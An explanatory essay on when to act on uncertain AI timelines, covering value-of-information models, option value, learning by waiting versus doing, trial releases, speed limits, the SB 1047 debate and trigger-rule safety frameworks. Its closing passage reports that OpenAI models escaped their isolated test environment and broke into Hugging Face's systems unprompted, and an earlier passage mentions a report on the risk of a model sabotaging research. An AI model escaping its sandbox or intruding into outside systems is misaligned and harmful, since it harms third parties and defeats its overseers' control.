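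Users of the model supply a probability distribution for the arrival of AGI, an estimate of how hard it is to make AGI safe, the growth rate of the funder's capital, a discount rate, and how fast the returns to spending diminish. They can also include a "fire alarm", a period just before arrival when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend much of its remaining capital. The model finds the spending schedule that gives the highest discounted probability that AGI goes well. For medium difficulty, the best schedule was to spend about 30 percent of the capital a year during the 2020s if the median arrival date was 2030, 12 percent if it was 2040 and 10 percent if it was 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3 percent a year.

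In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Tristan Cook (2022) then used the model to estimate the value of accurate timelines. Cook compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with a median of 2039. Cook calculated how much better the new best schedule is than the old one for a funder who switches from being nearly certain of one forecast to being nearly certain of the other.

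Cook's summary gives a gain of 40 percent for a funder who moves from the medium forecast to the short one, and 20 percent for the reverse. The worked cases suggest that these directions are reversed. In the main model, a funder who switches to the short forecast raises the probability of success from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20 percent. One who switches to the medium forecast raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35 percent. In the discussion, Cook also finds the largest gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines. That makes sense, because a funder who has spent everything by 2030 cannot get the money back, while one who has saved too much has still prepared a little.

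These gains apply only if the funder turns out to have been wrong, so a funder deciding whether to pay for a forecast has to multiply them by the chance of being wrong. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the short forecast, and spends accordingly, has a success probability of about 0.209. Learning which forecast is right would raise it to 0.211 on average, a gain of 1 percent. A funder who gives the two forecasts equal weight would gain more. Following the medium schedule gives 0.175, and learning which forecast is right first would raise that to 0.193, a gain of 10 percent. That gain is an upper limit, because a compromise schedule might do better than 0.175. If the model is right, though, raising the chance that AGI goes well by almost two percentage points would be worth far more than any forecasting project has ever cost.

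Few projects could settle the question so completely. Most move people's views by a few percentage points, and Cook found little or no gain when a funder's credence in the short forecast changed by less than 10 points. Even moving from 40 to 60 percent made very little difference, because expected success is nearly flat around the best schedule. The loss from a mistake there is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so a mistake half as big causes about a quarter of the loss.

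Cook's forecasts date from December 2022, and a quarter of the short forecast's probability fell on 2025 or earlier. Current forecasts still differ in a similar way, since Ord's median is 2038 and the AI Futures Project expects automated AI research in 2027. But 2027 was about four years away for Cook's funder and is now a few weeks away. A funder who becomes convinced of early arrival today has much less time to turn money into research, so the 20 percent gain has probably shrunk. The opposite mistake has probably become more harmful, because someone wrongly sure of 2027 would now try to spend the whole endowment within about a year, at poor returns. These are guesses based on how the model works, and a new run could prove them wrong.

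The finding about small revisions should still hold, since it depends on the flatness of the optimum rather than on particular dates. Cook's advice to spend faster under either forecast is less certain to hold, because it relied on 2022 estimates of the community's wealth and spending. One of the large funders that Cook and Corlouer mentioned, the FTX Foundation, collapsed that November along with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange.

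The advice also depends on the choice of model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models the same problem differently and finds that the best rate of spending never rises above 5 percent a year, even with an aggressive timeline. It qualifies this result with "If this model is correct. Which it's not." A funder who is unsure which model to use may learn more from studying the returns to spending than from studying dates. The best rate also depends on how hard it is to make AGI safe. In Cook and Corlouer's model, with a median of 2040, the best rate was about 18 percent if the problem was easy and 8 percent if it was hard. That difference is much bigger than the effect of moving the median from 2040 to 2050 at medium difficulty.

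A wrong forecast also does less harm when more of the work it leads to has other uses, so a better forecast is worth less. Forethought points out that research that prepares for AI to arrive early builds a community that could turn to other problems if AI comes late.

### Changing a belief and changing a choice

Researchers have also tried to identify the questions about AI whose answers would be most useful to forecasters. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of prediction. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewers then asked for earlier events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise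 forecasting questions.

Eight superforecasters judged all 75, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these and other ratings to choose a much smaller set. The same superforecasters and 11 experts then studied that set carefully, with each expert answering a few of the questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

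McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate what they called the value of information. They measured how far each possible answer would move a person's estimate of the probability of extinction, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. They weighted each movement by the probability of that answer, then divided the total by the most the person could learn. A score of 100 percent would mean that the answer settled whether extinction would happen.

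| Question | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the world's response does not reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high but safety indicators are poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
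| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, and experts from questions about whether alignment had succeeded. By the superforecasters' scores, the interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The ranking of individual questions is much less certain, because no difference between any two was statistically significant and single respondents produced some of the high scores. For example, one superforecaster would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if AI systems stopped many people from voting or travelling by 2030.

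These scores measure changes in belief, and Howard warned in 1966 against using such measures for decisions. In information theory, the amount of information in an event depends only on its probability, so losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally likely. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing an outcome that matters enormously, but their measure still leaves out what anyone would do differently after changing their beliefs.

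The average superforecaster in the main survey put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25 percent, and the average expert put it at about 17 percent. Learning that AI systems had stopped many people from voting or travelling would, on average, multiply the superforecasters' figure by 13 and the experts' by 1.9, giving about 3 percent and 32 percent. Suppose a strict audit law is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 1 percent, and a long pause if it is above 25 percent. After the news, the superforecasters would support the law, which the experts already wanted, and the experts would also support the pause, which the superforecasters would still reject. If the pause were the only option, the news would be worth nothing to the superforecasters, even though it changed their estimate by a much larger factor.

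Choosing questions by their value to a decision would require asking participants what they would do after each answer and how much they would lose by doing something else. The ranking would then differ between decision makers. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision only if the other is equivalent to the first with noise added. This is seldom true of two unrelated questions about AI, so no single score can rank them for everybody.

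METR's report on Anthropic moved published forecasts in November 2026, but its value to a reader depends on whether it moved their probability past a threshold, and how far past. In the example of the two programmes, evidence that lowers the chance of early arrival from 90 to 60 percent does not change the choice. Evidence that lowers it from 22 to 18 percent does, but saves only 2, because the programmes are almost equally good at 18 percent. Evidence that lowers it from 22 to 2 percent saves 18.

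### What forecasting costs

McCaslin and colleagues say a main limitation of their method is how much labour it takes. The team had to hold the interviews and also write 75 questions with rules for deciding the answers. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less keen to rate the questions afterwards. The researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, and using language models or paid crowds for some of the work.

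The planner with two programmes should subtract such costs from the value of the study. If the 80 percent study costs 4, it is worth buying when the chance of early arrival is 20 percent, because its value is then 9.6, but not when the chance is 10 percent, because its value is then only 2.8.

Late results are worth less. Suppose that by the time the study is finished, a crash programme could avert only half of the loss from early arrival. At the threshold, perfect information would then be worth 6 instead of 16, and the 80 percent study 1.6 instead of 9.6. Results that come after the last useful date for starting the programme are worth nothing to this planner.

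The conditional trees project has a severe form of this problem. Experts found the questions about 2050 to 2070 far more informative than those about 2030, with average scores of 5.9 and 0.6 percent. That is as one would expect, because much of the outcome will be known by 2070, but nobody who has to choose a policy in 2026 can wait for the answers. Even the 2030 questions will be answered too late for a government worried about 2027. The research was also slow. The team began in May 2022 and published in August 2024, in a field where forecasters sometimes move their medians by a year or more within months.

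One objection to debating dates is that it takes time away from work on the risk itself. A researcher who spends three months studying timelines gives up about 2.5 percent of ten years' work, so the study has to make the remaining work at least that much more useful. If AI is only a year away, three months is a quarter of the researcher's remaining time, and hardly any forecast could improve the other nine months enough to make up for the loss. People who are already confident that AI will arrive very early therefore have good reason to stop debating the date, unless they are about to do something they could not undo if they were wrong.

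Time spent improving a forecast is easier to justify when many others will use the result. A three-month study that helps a thousand people choose better projects takes very little time per person helped. If those thousand people each spend a week going over the same arguments, they use about 19 years of work between them. This is wasteful, because most would lose little by adopting a published distribution and checking whether their own decision is near its threshold.

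The other version is that officials use uncertainty about dates as an excuse for doing nothing. Critics can use the value of information to test this, by asking what result would change the officials' choice. In the example, a planner who puts the chance of early arrival at 50 percent can't justify waiting for another 80 percent study before starting the crash programme, because no result would make the ordinary programme the better choice. At 20 percent, the same request would be reasonable if the answer came in time.

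## When it pays to wait and learn

Waiting for another study lets a government choose with better information, but only among the options still open when the study arrives. Economists call the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "option value." Since the 1970s, they have analyzed when that gain is large enough to justify delay.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner choosing whether to preserve or develop a wild area. The planner can still develop a preserved area later but cannot restore a developed one. If better estimates of the benefits will become available later, developing now gives up the chance to use them. Arrow and Fisher showed that this counts against development even for a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry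 independently reached the same conclusion that year. He found that planners who follow the certainty-equivalence rule, which replaces every uncertain quantity with its average, choose irreversible options too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building now has an expected net value of $600, so the textbook rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of $773 today. Waiting is worth $173 more because the company avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

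When a project's value fluctuates, a company has to decide how much the project must be worth before committing to it. In Dixit and Pindyck's standard case, where the value varies by about 20 percent a year, the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. More uncertainty raises that threshold. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, finds the same for companies adopting AI, but distinguishes a small pilot from full deployment. Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to experiment more now and commit later.

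### Two irreversible sides

Opponents of early AI regulation and supporters of slower AI development can both appeal to this theory. Opponents of early regulation have reasons to wait because a company cannot recover the money it spends redesigning products to meet a new rule, and patients cannot get back the years in which a rule delayed a useful medicine. But there are also reasons to wait before building or releasing AI systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies, and a death caused by an AI system is permanent.

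Climate economists faced the same problem earlier. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Pindyck pointed out that spending on equipment to cut emissions is a sunk cost, which favours delay, while the damage from emissions may be permanent, which favours acting early. The net effect depends on the relative size of the two. The same is true of AI, so "we should wait until we know more" is an incomplete argument unless the speaker explains what should wait and what will continue in the meantime.

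The theory favours measures that are easy to reverse. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement more easily than it can reassemble a research team that a ban has scattered. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one it has published. Gibson and Tang, writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, propose treating AI regulation as an investment with built-in options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They still think policymakers should err on the side of caution, because some of the possible harms are close to existential. The two recommendations are compatible as long as the cautious rule is easy to change.

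### What a year's wait costs

Suppose a protective measure costs 40 and prevents a harm of 100, and the danger has a 50% chance of being real. Never acting has an expected cost of 50, which is more than the cost of the measure, so a planner who could not learn anything more would act now.

Now suppose that a year's wait reveals the truth. If the danger is not real, the planner pays nothing. If it is real, it strikes within the year with probability h and costs 100. Otherwise the planner adopts the measure at the end of the year and pays 40. The expected cost of waiting is

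0.5 × [100h + 40(1 − h)] = 20 + 30h

Waiting is better than acting now if its expected cost is less than 40, which is true when h, the chance that a real danger strikes within the year, is below two thirds. If h is 10 percent, waiting has an expected cost of 23, which is 17 less than acting now.

The limit of two thirds falls quickly as the harm grows. With a harm of 200, the planner should wait only if h is below 25 percent, and with a harm of 1,000, only if it is below about 4 percent. Doubt about whether the danger is real raises the limit. If the harm is 1,000 but has only a 10 percent chance of being real, waiting is better as long as h is below 37.5 percent. Two officials who both expect a quiet year could therefore disagree about waiting because one thinks the danger probably isn't real.

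The example also assumes that the planner learns for certain whether the danger is real. Suppose instead that the year produces only a study, which is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the danger is real. The planner acts after a warning and does nothing otherwise. If the study is right 80 percent of the time, waiting costs 30 + 24h.

| Accuracy of the study | Cost of waiting | Waiting is better if h is below |
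|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 + 30h | 67% |
| 90% | 25 + 27h | 56% |
| 80% | 30 + 24h | 42% |
| 70% | 35 + 21h | 24% |
| 60% | 40 + 18h | Never better |

At 60 percent accuracy, the planner gains nothing from the study even if the year is perfectly safe. Waiting a year while nobody does the research is even worse. People who recommend waiting for evidence therefore need a reason to expect good evidence by a particular time, and someone has to pay to collect it.

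These rules extend the earlier start-now rules, which assumed that the planner learns nothing by waiting. They still assume that waiting does not change the danger itself.

### Learning by waiting

In the example, the truth comes out after a year regardless of what anyone does with AI. Economists call this learning by waiting. With learning by doing, people find out about a technology only by building or using it. Whether slow or fast adoption is best in economic models depends largely on which kind of learning applies to AI.

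The best-known model of learning by waiting is in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). It describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using the technology is damaged, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

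Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. As the chance falls, using the technology in more sectors becomes worthwhile, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should therefore be gradual, and it typically speeds up later.

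Adoption should also be very slow. In the example, a disaster would cause damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

When the damage from a technology would exceed what it produces, faster growth in its capabilities is a reason to take longer to finish adopting it. Damage grows along with those capabilities, so a faster-growing technology does more harm when something goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of their total value. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt more.

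The switch is slow partly because the example assumes the two technologies start out equally good, so at first nobody gains anything by taking the risk. By the model's formula, the first sectors should switch after about 18 years with the slower-growing technology and about 9 years with the faster one. Sectors would switch sooner to a technology that was already much better than what it replaced.

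The more important assumption is that people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology. An economy that had banned AI would become confident that AI is safe as quickly as one that used it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. They suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work. Their model also covers only adoption. It assumes the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so it doesn't directly address whether to pause the training of more capable systems.

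Private companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but would require detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A simpler policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without a disaster. This also improves on leaving companies alone.

### Learning by doing

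In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changed the assumption about learning and got a different answer. His model has two periods, and a planner decides how widely people use AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of discovering the harm without anyone adopting AI.

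This invented example shows how much depends on the kind of learning. Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. The laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting a real harm. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for an optimist, who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent, and a pessimist, who puts it at 28 percent.

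| How people learn | Can adoption be undone? | Optimist (20%) | Pessimist (28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not | Either | Full | None |
| By doing | Yes | Full | Full |
| By doing | No | 69% | 42% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | Full | None |
| In the laboratory | No | None | None |

If adoption is reversible and people learn only by doing, even the pessimist should adopt AI everywhere. The pessimist expects to lose 0.12 in the first period but has a 72 percent chance of learning that AI is safe, which makes the second period worth 0.65. If adoption is irreversible, the optimist slows down to limit the damage from a mistake, while the pessimist still adopts some AI to find out whether it is safe. If adoption is irreversible and there is a good laboratory, both should wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman conclude.

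Gans observes that laboratory tests can show a product's direct effects but not what happens after millions of people have changed their behaviour in response. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still alter how people treat each other over several years. Drug trials and building codes work better because what they test behaves much the same outside the laboratory.

A more serious limit of learning by doing is that society has to survive the harms it learns from. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which build up with use and leave people able to respond. If the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, there is no second period in which to use the information. The argument for rapid adoption is therefore much stronger for AI tutors than for a system that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

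### Trial release

One compromise is to learn from a small trial. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information, but it exposes more people to harm. The best size balances the value of that information for the later decision against the expected net harm from each extra user. An unregulated developer would run too large a trial, because it is more optimistic than society and bears only a small part of the harm.

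Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct limits work better here than taxing harm, which economists usually recommend. A tax charged after the damage fails because optimistic developers do not expect to pay much. A tax charged in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, but the regulator cannot observe their optimism, and if asked, they would pretend to be pessimists to lower their bill. With direct limits, the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. It allows full release when uncertainty about the harm is low. When uncertainty is high, it caps the size of the trial, looks at the results, and either approves the system or has it withdrawn.

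Financial regulators already allow similar trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, in which companies try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. For AI, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a trial of the kind they describe. They recall that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks. However, Anthropic chose the restriction itself, while in their model a regulator decides how large the trial may be and whether the system passes.

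If a release cannot be undone, the regulator skips the trial stage, approving systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbidding the rest. This is because the model represents an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so information from a trial has no use. In Gans's model, by contrast, an irreversible first step still helps the planner decide whether to take a larger one, which is why the pessimist in the table adopts 42 percent. Gans's treatment seems closer to the real choice about AI, because a hospital that could never remove an AI system would still provide evidence for hospitals that had not yet installed it.

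### Speed limits

Companies learn about AI both by building it and by waiting, and they usually know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a policy that works in that situation. Their model rests on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad. Scaling it up makes society better off in the first case and worse off in the second.
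- Nobody can scale it back down.
- One company controls it and knows at least as much about it as the regulator does, but the regulator does not know how or what the company learns.
- The company and society agree about which outcomes are good, but the company feels less of the harm or receives more than its share of the gains.

The policy under study is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale the technology by each date. Below the cap, the company chooses freely and pays no tax. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, using only its own information, and adjusts the cap as it learns more.

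Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result. The guarantee holds however the company learns and for any preferences that fit the assumptions. The main idea of the proof is that if the company stays below the cap, it must have learned something that makes going further look unwise. Society has more to lose than the company, so it is better off too. If the company goes right up to the cap, society does no worse than it would have with the regulator in charge.

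Many policies work only if the regulator can commit to them, because it will later be tempted to change them. The second theorem shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace, whatever happens.

This is a stronger case for a speed limit than the general idea that slower is safer, but the theorems do not cover rivals. A cap on one company does not restrain a competitor in another country. The regulator also needs a good estimate of the danger to set the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to enforce them.

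*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why the cap has to be a hard one. They call the danger weak optimism. Each year without a disaster makes the company a little more confident, and that confidence may be just enough to justify continuing, given the company's own stakes, when society would prefer to stop on the same evidence. A hard cap stops this, but under a tax on development it can continue year after year, with no limit to how bad the outcome may be. The problem is most likely with harms that come rarely and all at once, such as an engineered pandemic, because a long quiet period is then normal even if the technology is dangerous.

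### When choosing and learning cannot be separated

Gans's pessimist faces a problem that the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called dual control in 1960, because each action both moves the system towards its goal and produces information about how the system works. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar car may tap the brakes on an empty road to learn how they respond before needing them, even though slowing down there has no other use.

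In the certainty-equivalence problems that Simon and Theil studied, the planner can estimate first and choose afterwards, because no action makes the next estimate better or worse. In the calculations of the value of a study, the chance of each result was also the same whatever the planner did in the meantime. Under dual control it depends on the planner's first act, a. The planner should choose the a that minimises

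Σ P(s | a) × min_b Σ P(t | s, a) × loss(a, b, t)

Here s is what the planner observes, b is the later act, and t is whatever is uncertain, such as the arrival date or whether the danger is real.

Suppose Gans's pessimist estimates the chance of harm first and then separately chooses the best act for that estimate. If the estimate is 28 percent, the best act is not to adopt the technology. Nobody then learns anything, so the estimate is still 28 percent next year, and the pessimist keeps rejecting a technology that is probably safe. If adoption is reversible, planning both steps together gives an expected gain of about 0.53 instead of zero.

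This limits how far forecasters and decision makers can divide their work. Whether AI is dangerous does not depend on what the planner chooses, so today's forecast can still be the same for every option, but the choice affects what forecasts people will be able to make next year. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace came from watching the company build them, and a complete halt would have ended that source of evidence. A halt could also free researchers to study existing models more carefully. A forecaster who wants to help a government choose should therefore estimate what people would learn under each option, and how soon, as well as how likely the danger is.

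If laboratory tests or a small trial can answer the question, wide deployment adds risk and little information. In the dual control example, the driver taps the brakes on an empty road because a mistake there is unlikely to do much harm. Dual control therefore does not show that building is always the best way to learn.

### Was it too early to regulate in 2024?

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harms, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in the summer of 2024 that the bill was premature. His article *The Timing of AI Regulation* pointed out that the bill would not have applied to any model then available to the public. He wanted to wait until the danger was more clearly demonstrated, so that legislators could base a law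 on evidence and aim it at the most likely risks. He thought the federal government, rather than California, would probably write that law.

Supporters of the bill replied that by then it would be too late. Ball answered that they had to hold three beliefs at once:

1. AI models will jump from being nearly harmless to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will control those models. Either the most advanced ones will be open from the start, or closed companies will guard theirs badly, or open developers will soon copy them, or a malicious group will build its own.
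3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the first belief the most plausible and the third the least plausible. He recalled that during the pandemic, the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks.

In terms of the worked example, Ball thought that h was low, that a year or two would produce a good signal, and that the measure would still be available afterwards at a similar price. His list usefully divides the question, but the third item is too demanding. Waiting can fail even when policymakers care a great deal, if they are slow. A legislature may pass a law in weeks and still need years to find qualified auditors. The pandemic is also an awkward precedent, because governments acted when people were already dying.

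David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. In the example, the cost of the measure therefore rises during the year. If it rises from 40 to 70, waiting is better only when h is below one third. If it doubles to 80, then even though the planner learns the whole truth, waiting is never better.

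The International AI Safety Report describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI can advance so quickly that policymakers have to act before there is much evidence about a risk. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared when the danger appears. Collingridge worried mainly about control becoming harder over time, while the report puts more emphasis on h. Ball discusses h at length but says little about how control might become harder, apart from noting that the government could seize AI companies' computers if it had to.

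Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. That advice would not have settled the argument over SB 1047, because each side thought the other's mistake would be harder to correct.

The governor of California vetoed the bill in September 2024, so Ball got the delay he wanted, and some of what followed supports him. A year later California enacted SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It drew on an expert report that the governor commissioned after the veto, which is roughly how Ball thought waiting would improve the law. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 now "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant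 harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal.

That judgement came before the cryptographic discoveries of late 2026, and a quiet period is weak evidence in any case. Suppose someone in 2024 gave the danger a 50 percent chance of being real and, if it was real, a 10 percent chance of striking each year. Two quiet years should lower the chance that it is real only to about 45 percent. In those years, people learned mostly from studying the models and much less from the absence of disasters.

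The evidence on Ball's three beliefs is mixed. One of them concerns sudden jumps. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic reported in July 2026 affected no system in use, but the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December affected systems in use. That change took five months, which is less than the shortest period Ball had in mind, although the result was not catastrophic.

On control, both companies kept their methods private, and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. Ball had expected this caution from closed developers, but he was less prepared for the speed of open developers. He had considered Meta and Mistral, which have investors and reputations to protect in the West. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI released its first. This makes his second belief more plausible, but it hardly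 helps the case for SB 1047, because a California law has little force in China.

On the third belief, governments have responded, but slowly. California passed a law, but its auditor registry is still years away. Ball expected evidence to prompt Congress to act, but as of November Congress had not passed its bills.

Waiting in 2024 probably did little harm, and it led to a better-designed state law. Waiting is not necessarily right in December 2026, because the numbers in the calculation have changed. Someone who accepts the forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 should use a higher h than Ball did and expect less time between a clear warning and the harm. Ball ended his essay by conceding that if radically new capabilities were coming soon, the country might well need a new kind of policy. But he did not specify what evidence would be enough, so readers could agree with him in 2024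 and still have no agreed point at which to stop waiting.

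## Deciding the response now and its timing later

People can decide in advance when to stop waiting by adopting a trigger rule, which is a commitment to respond in a specific way once someone observes a specific sign. The occupants of a building do this when they agree to leave whenever the fire alarm sounds, without having to predict when a fire will happen.

A usable rule has five parts. For the fire alarm, the indicator is smoke, the threshold is the amount that sets off the detector, the response is to leave by the stairs, and the time to respond is the few minutes it takes to empty the building. The fifth part, who decides, hardly matters for an alarm that sounds automatically, but it matters a great deal for AI because somebody has to interpret the tests.

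### The warning interval

A trigger rule helps only if the response takes effect before the harm. Let W be the warning interval, from the moment the indicator crosses the threshold until the danger arrives. Let D be the detection delay, which includes the wait for the next test, the analysis and the time people need to agree on what the results mean. With d as the lead time, the rule is safe when

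W > D + d

In this invented example, an index of AI capability rises by 10 points a year, and AI becomes dangerous at 100. A company promises to start installing protection against model theft when the index reaches 80, which gives a warning interval of two years. It tests every six months and takes a month to reach a verdict, so it may learn of the crossing up to seven months late. The protection takes 15 months to install, so it is ready within 22 months of the crossing, at least two months before AI becomes dangerous.

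Now suppose that progress doubles to 20 points a year. The index goes from 80 to 100 in 12 months, but the company may still need 22, so the protection could arrive ten months too late even though the company has done exactly what it promised.

To get 22 months of warning at the higher speed, the company would have to set the threshold at about 63. If the index has already passed 63, the company has to start at once and cut its delays. If it tested monthly and reached a verdict a month after each test, it would reduce D to two months and have ten months to install the protection.

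A trigger rule requires a forecast of an interval instead of a date. The company can use its rule without knowing whether the index will reach 80 next spring or in 2040, but it must forecast how fast the index will rise after that, because its original rule fails if progress is faster than about 11 points a year. If the company will accept a 10 percent chance of being late, it needs the speed that progress has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

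That interval may be just as hard to forecast. If AI speeds up AI research, progress will accelerate at about the time the rule is meant to work. METR has already estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The company must also know where the danger begins. If it begins at 90 instead of 100, the warning interval is half as long.

A lower threshold gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms. Suppose that 5 percent of new models are close to being dangerous and that a test is right 90 percent of the time. Only about a third of its alarms will be genuine. Those odds justify spending 5 to prevent a loss of 100, but not spending 40. Early thresholds should therefore trigger less costly responses, and more costly ones should wait for stronger evidence. Google DeepMind has moved in this direction. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn,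 King and Dragan, 2025) described the company's "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner.

### If-then commitments

Trigger rules for AI became popular in 2023 and 2024. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, credits METR, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the British government, among others, with pioneering them. Karnofsky wrote the standard introduction, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under a typical rule, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay if they are not ready.

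His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer should release it only if determined users reliably fail to get that help, and should store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should not even keep the model. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), he proposed six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

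Karnofsky expected the approach to appeal to people who disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who think it is imminent would expect real safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come would expect the approach to require little more than testing.

This capability is hard to test. Ideally, researchers would give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that test safely. Using a harmless pathogen instead is slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, though it may have failed only because the testers did not prompt it well. A pass proves little, because the model may have memorised similar questions or may be unable to do the harder parts. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that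 the capability is near.

Easy tests work well until models pass them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its safety case did not depend on that judgement alone.

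### OpenAI reaches a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of them needs stronger security, and usually safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified any. OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model reached that threshold.

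The first serious incident came from models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped their isolated environment during internal tests of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the tests.

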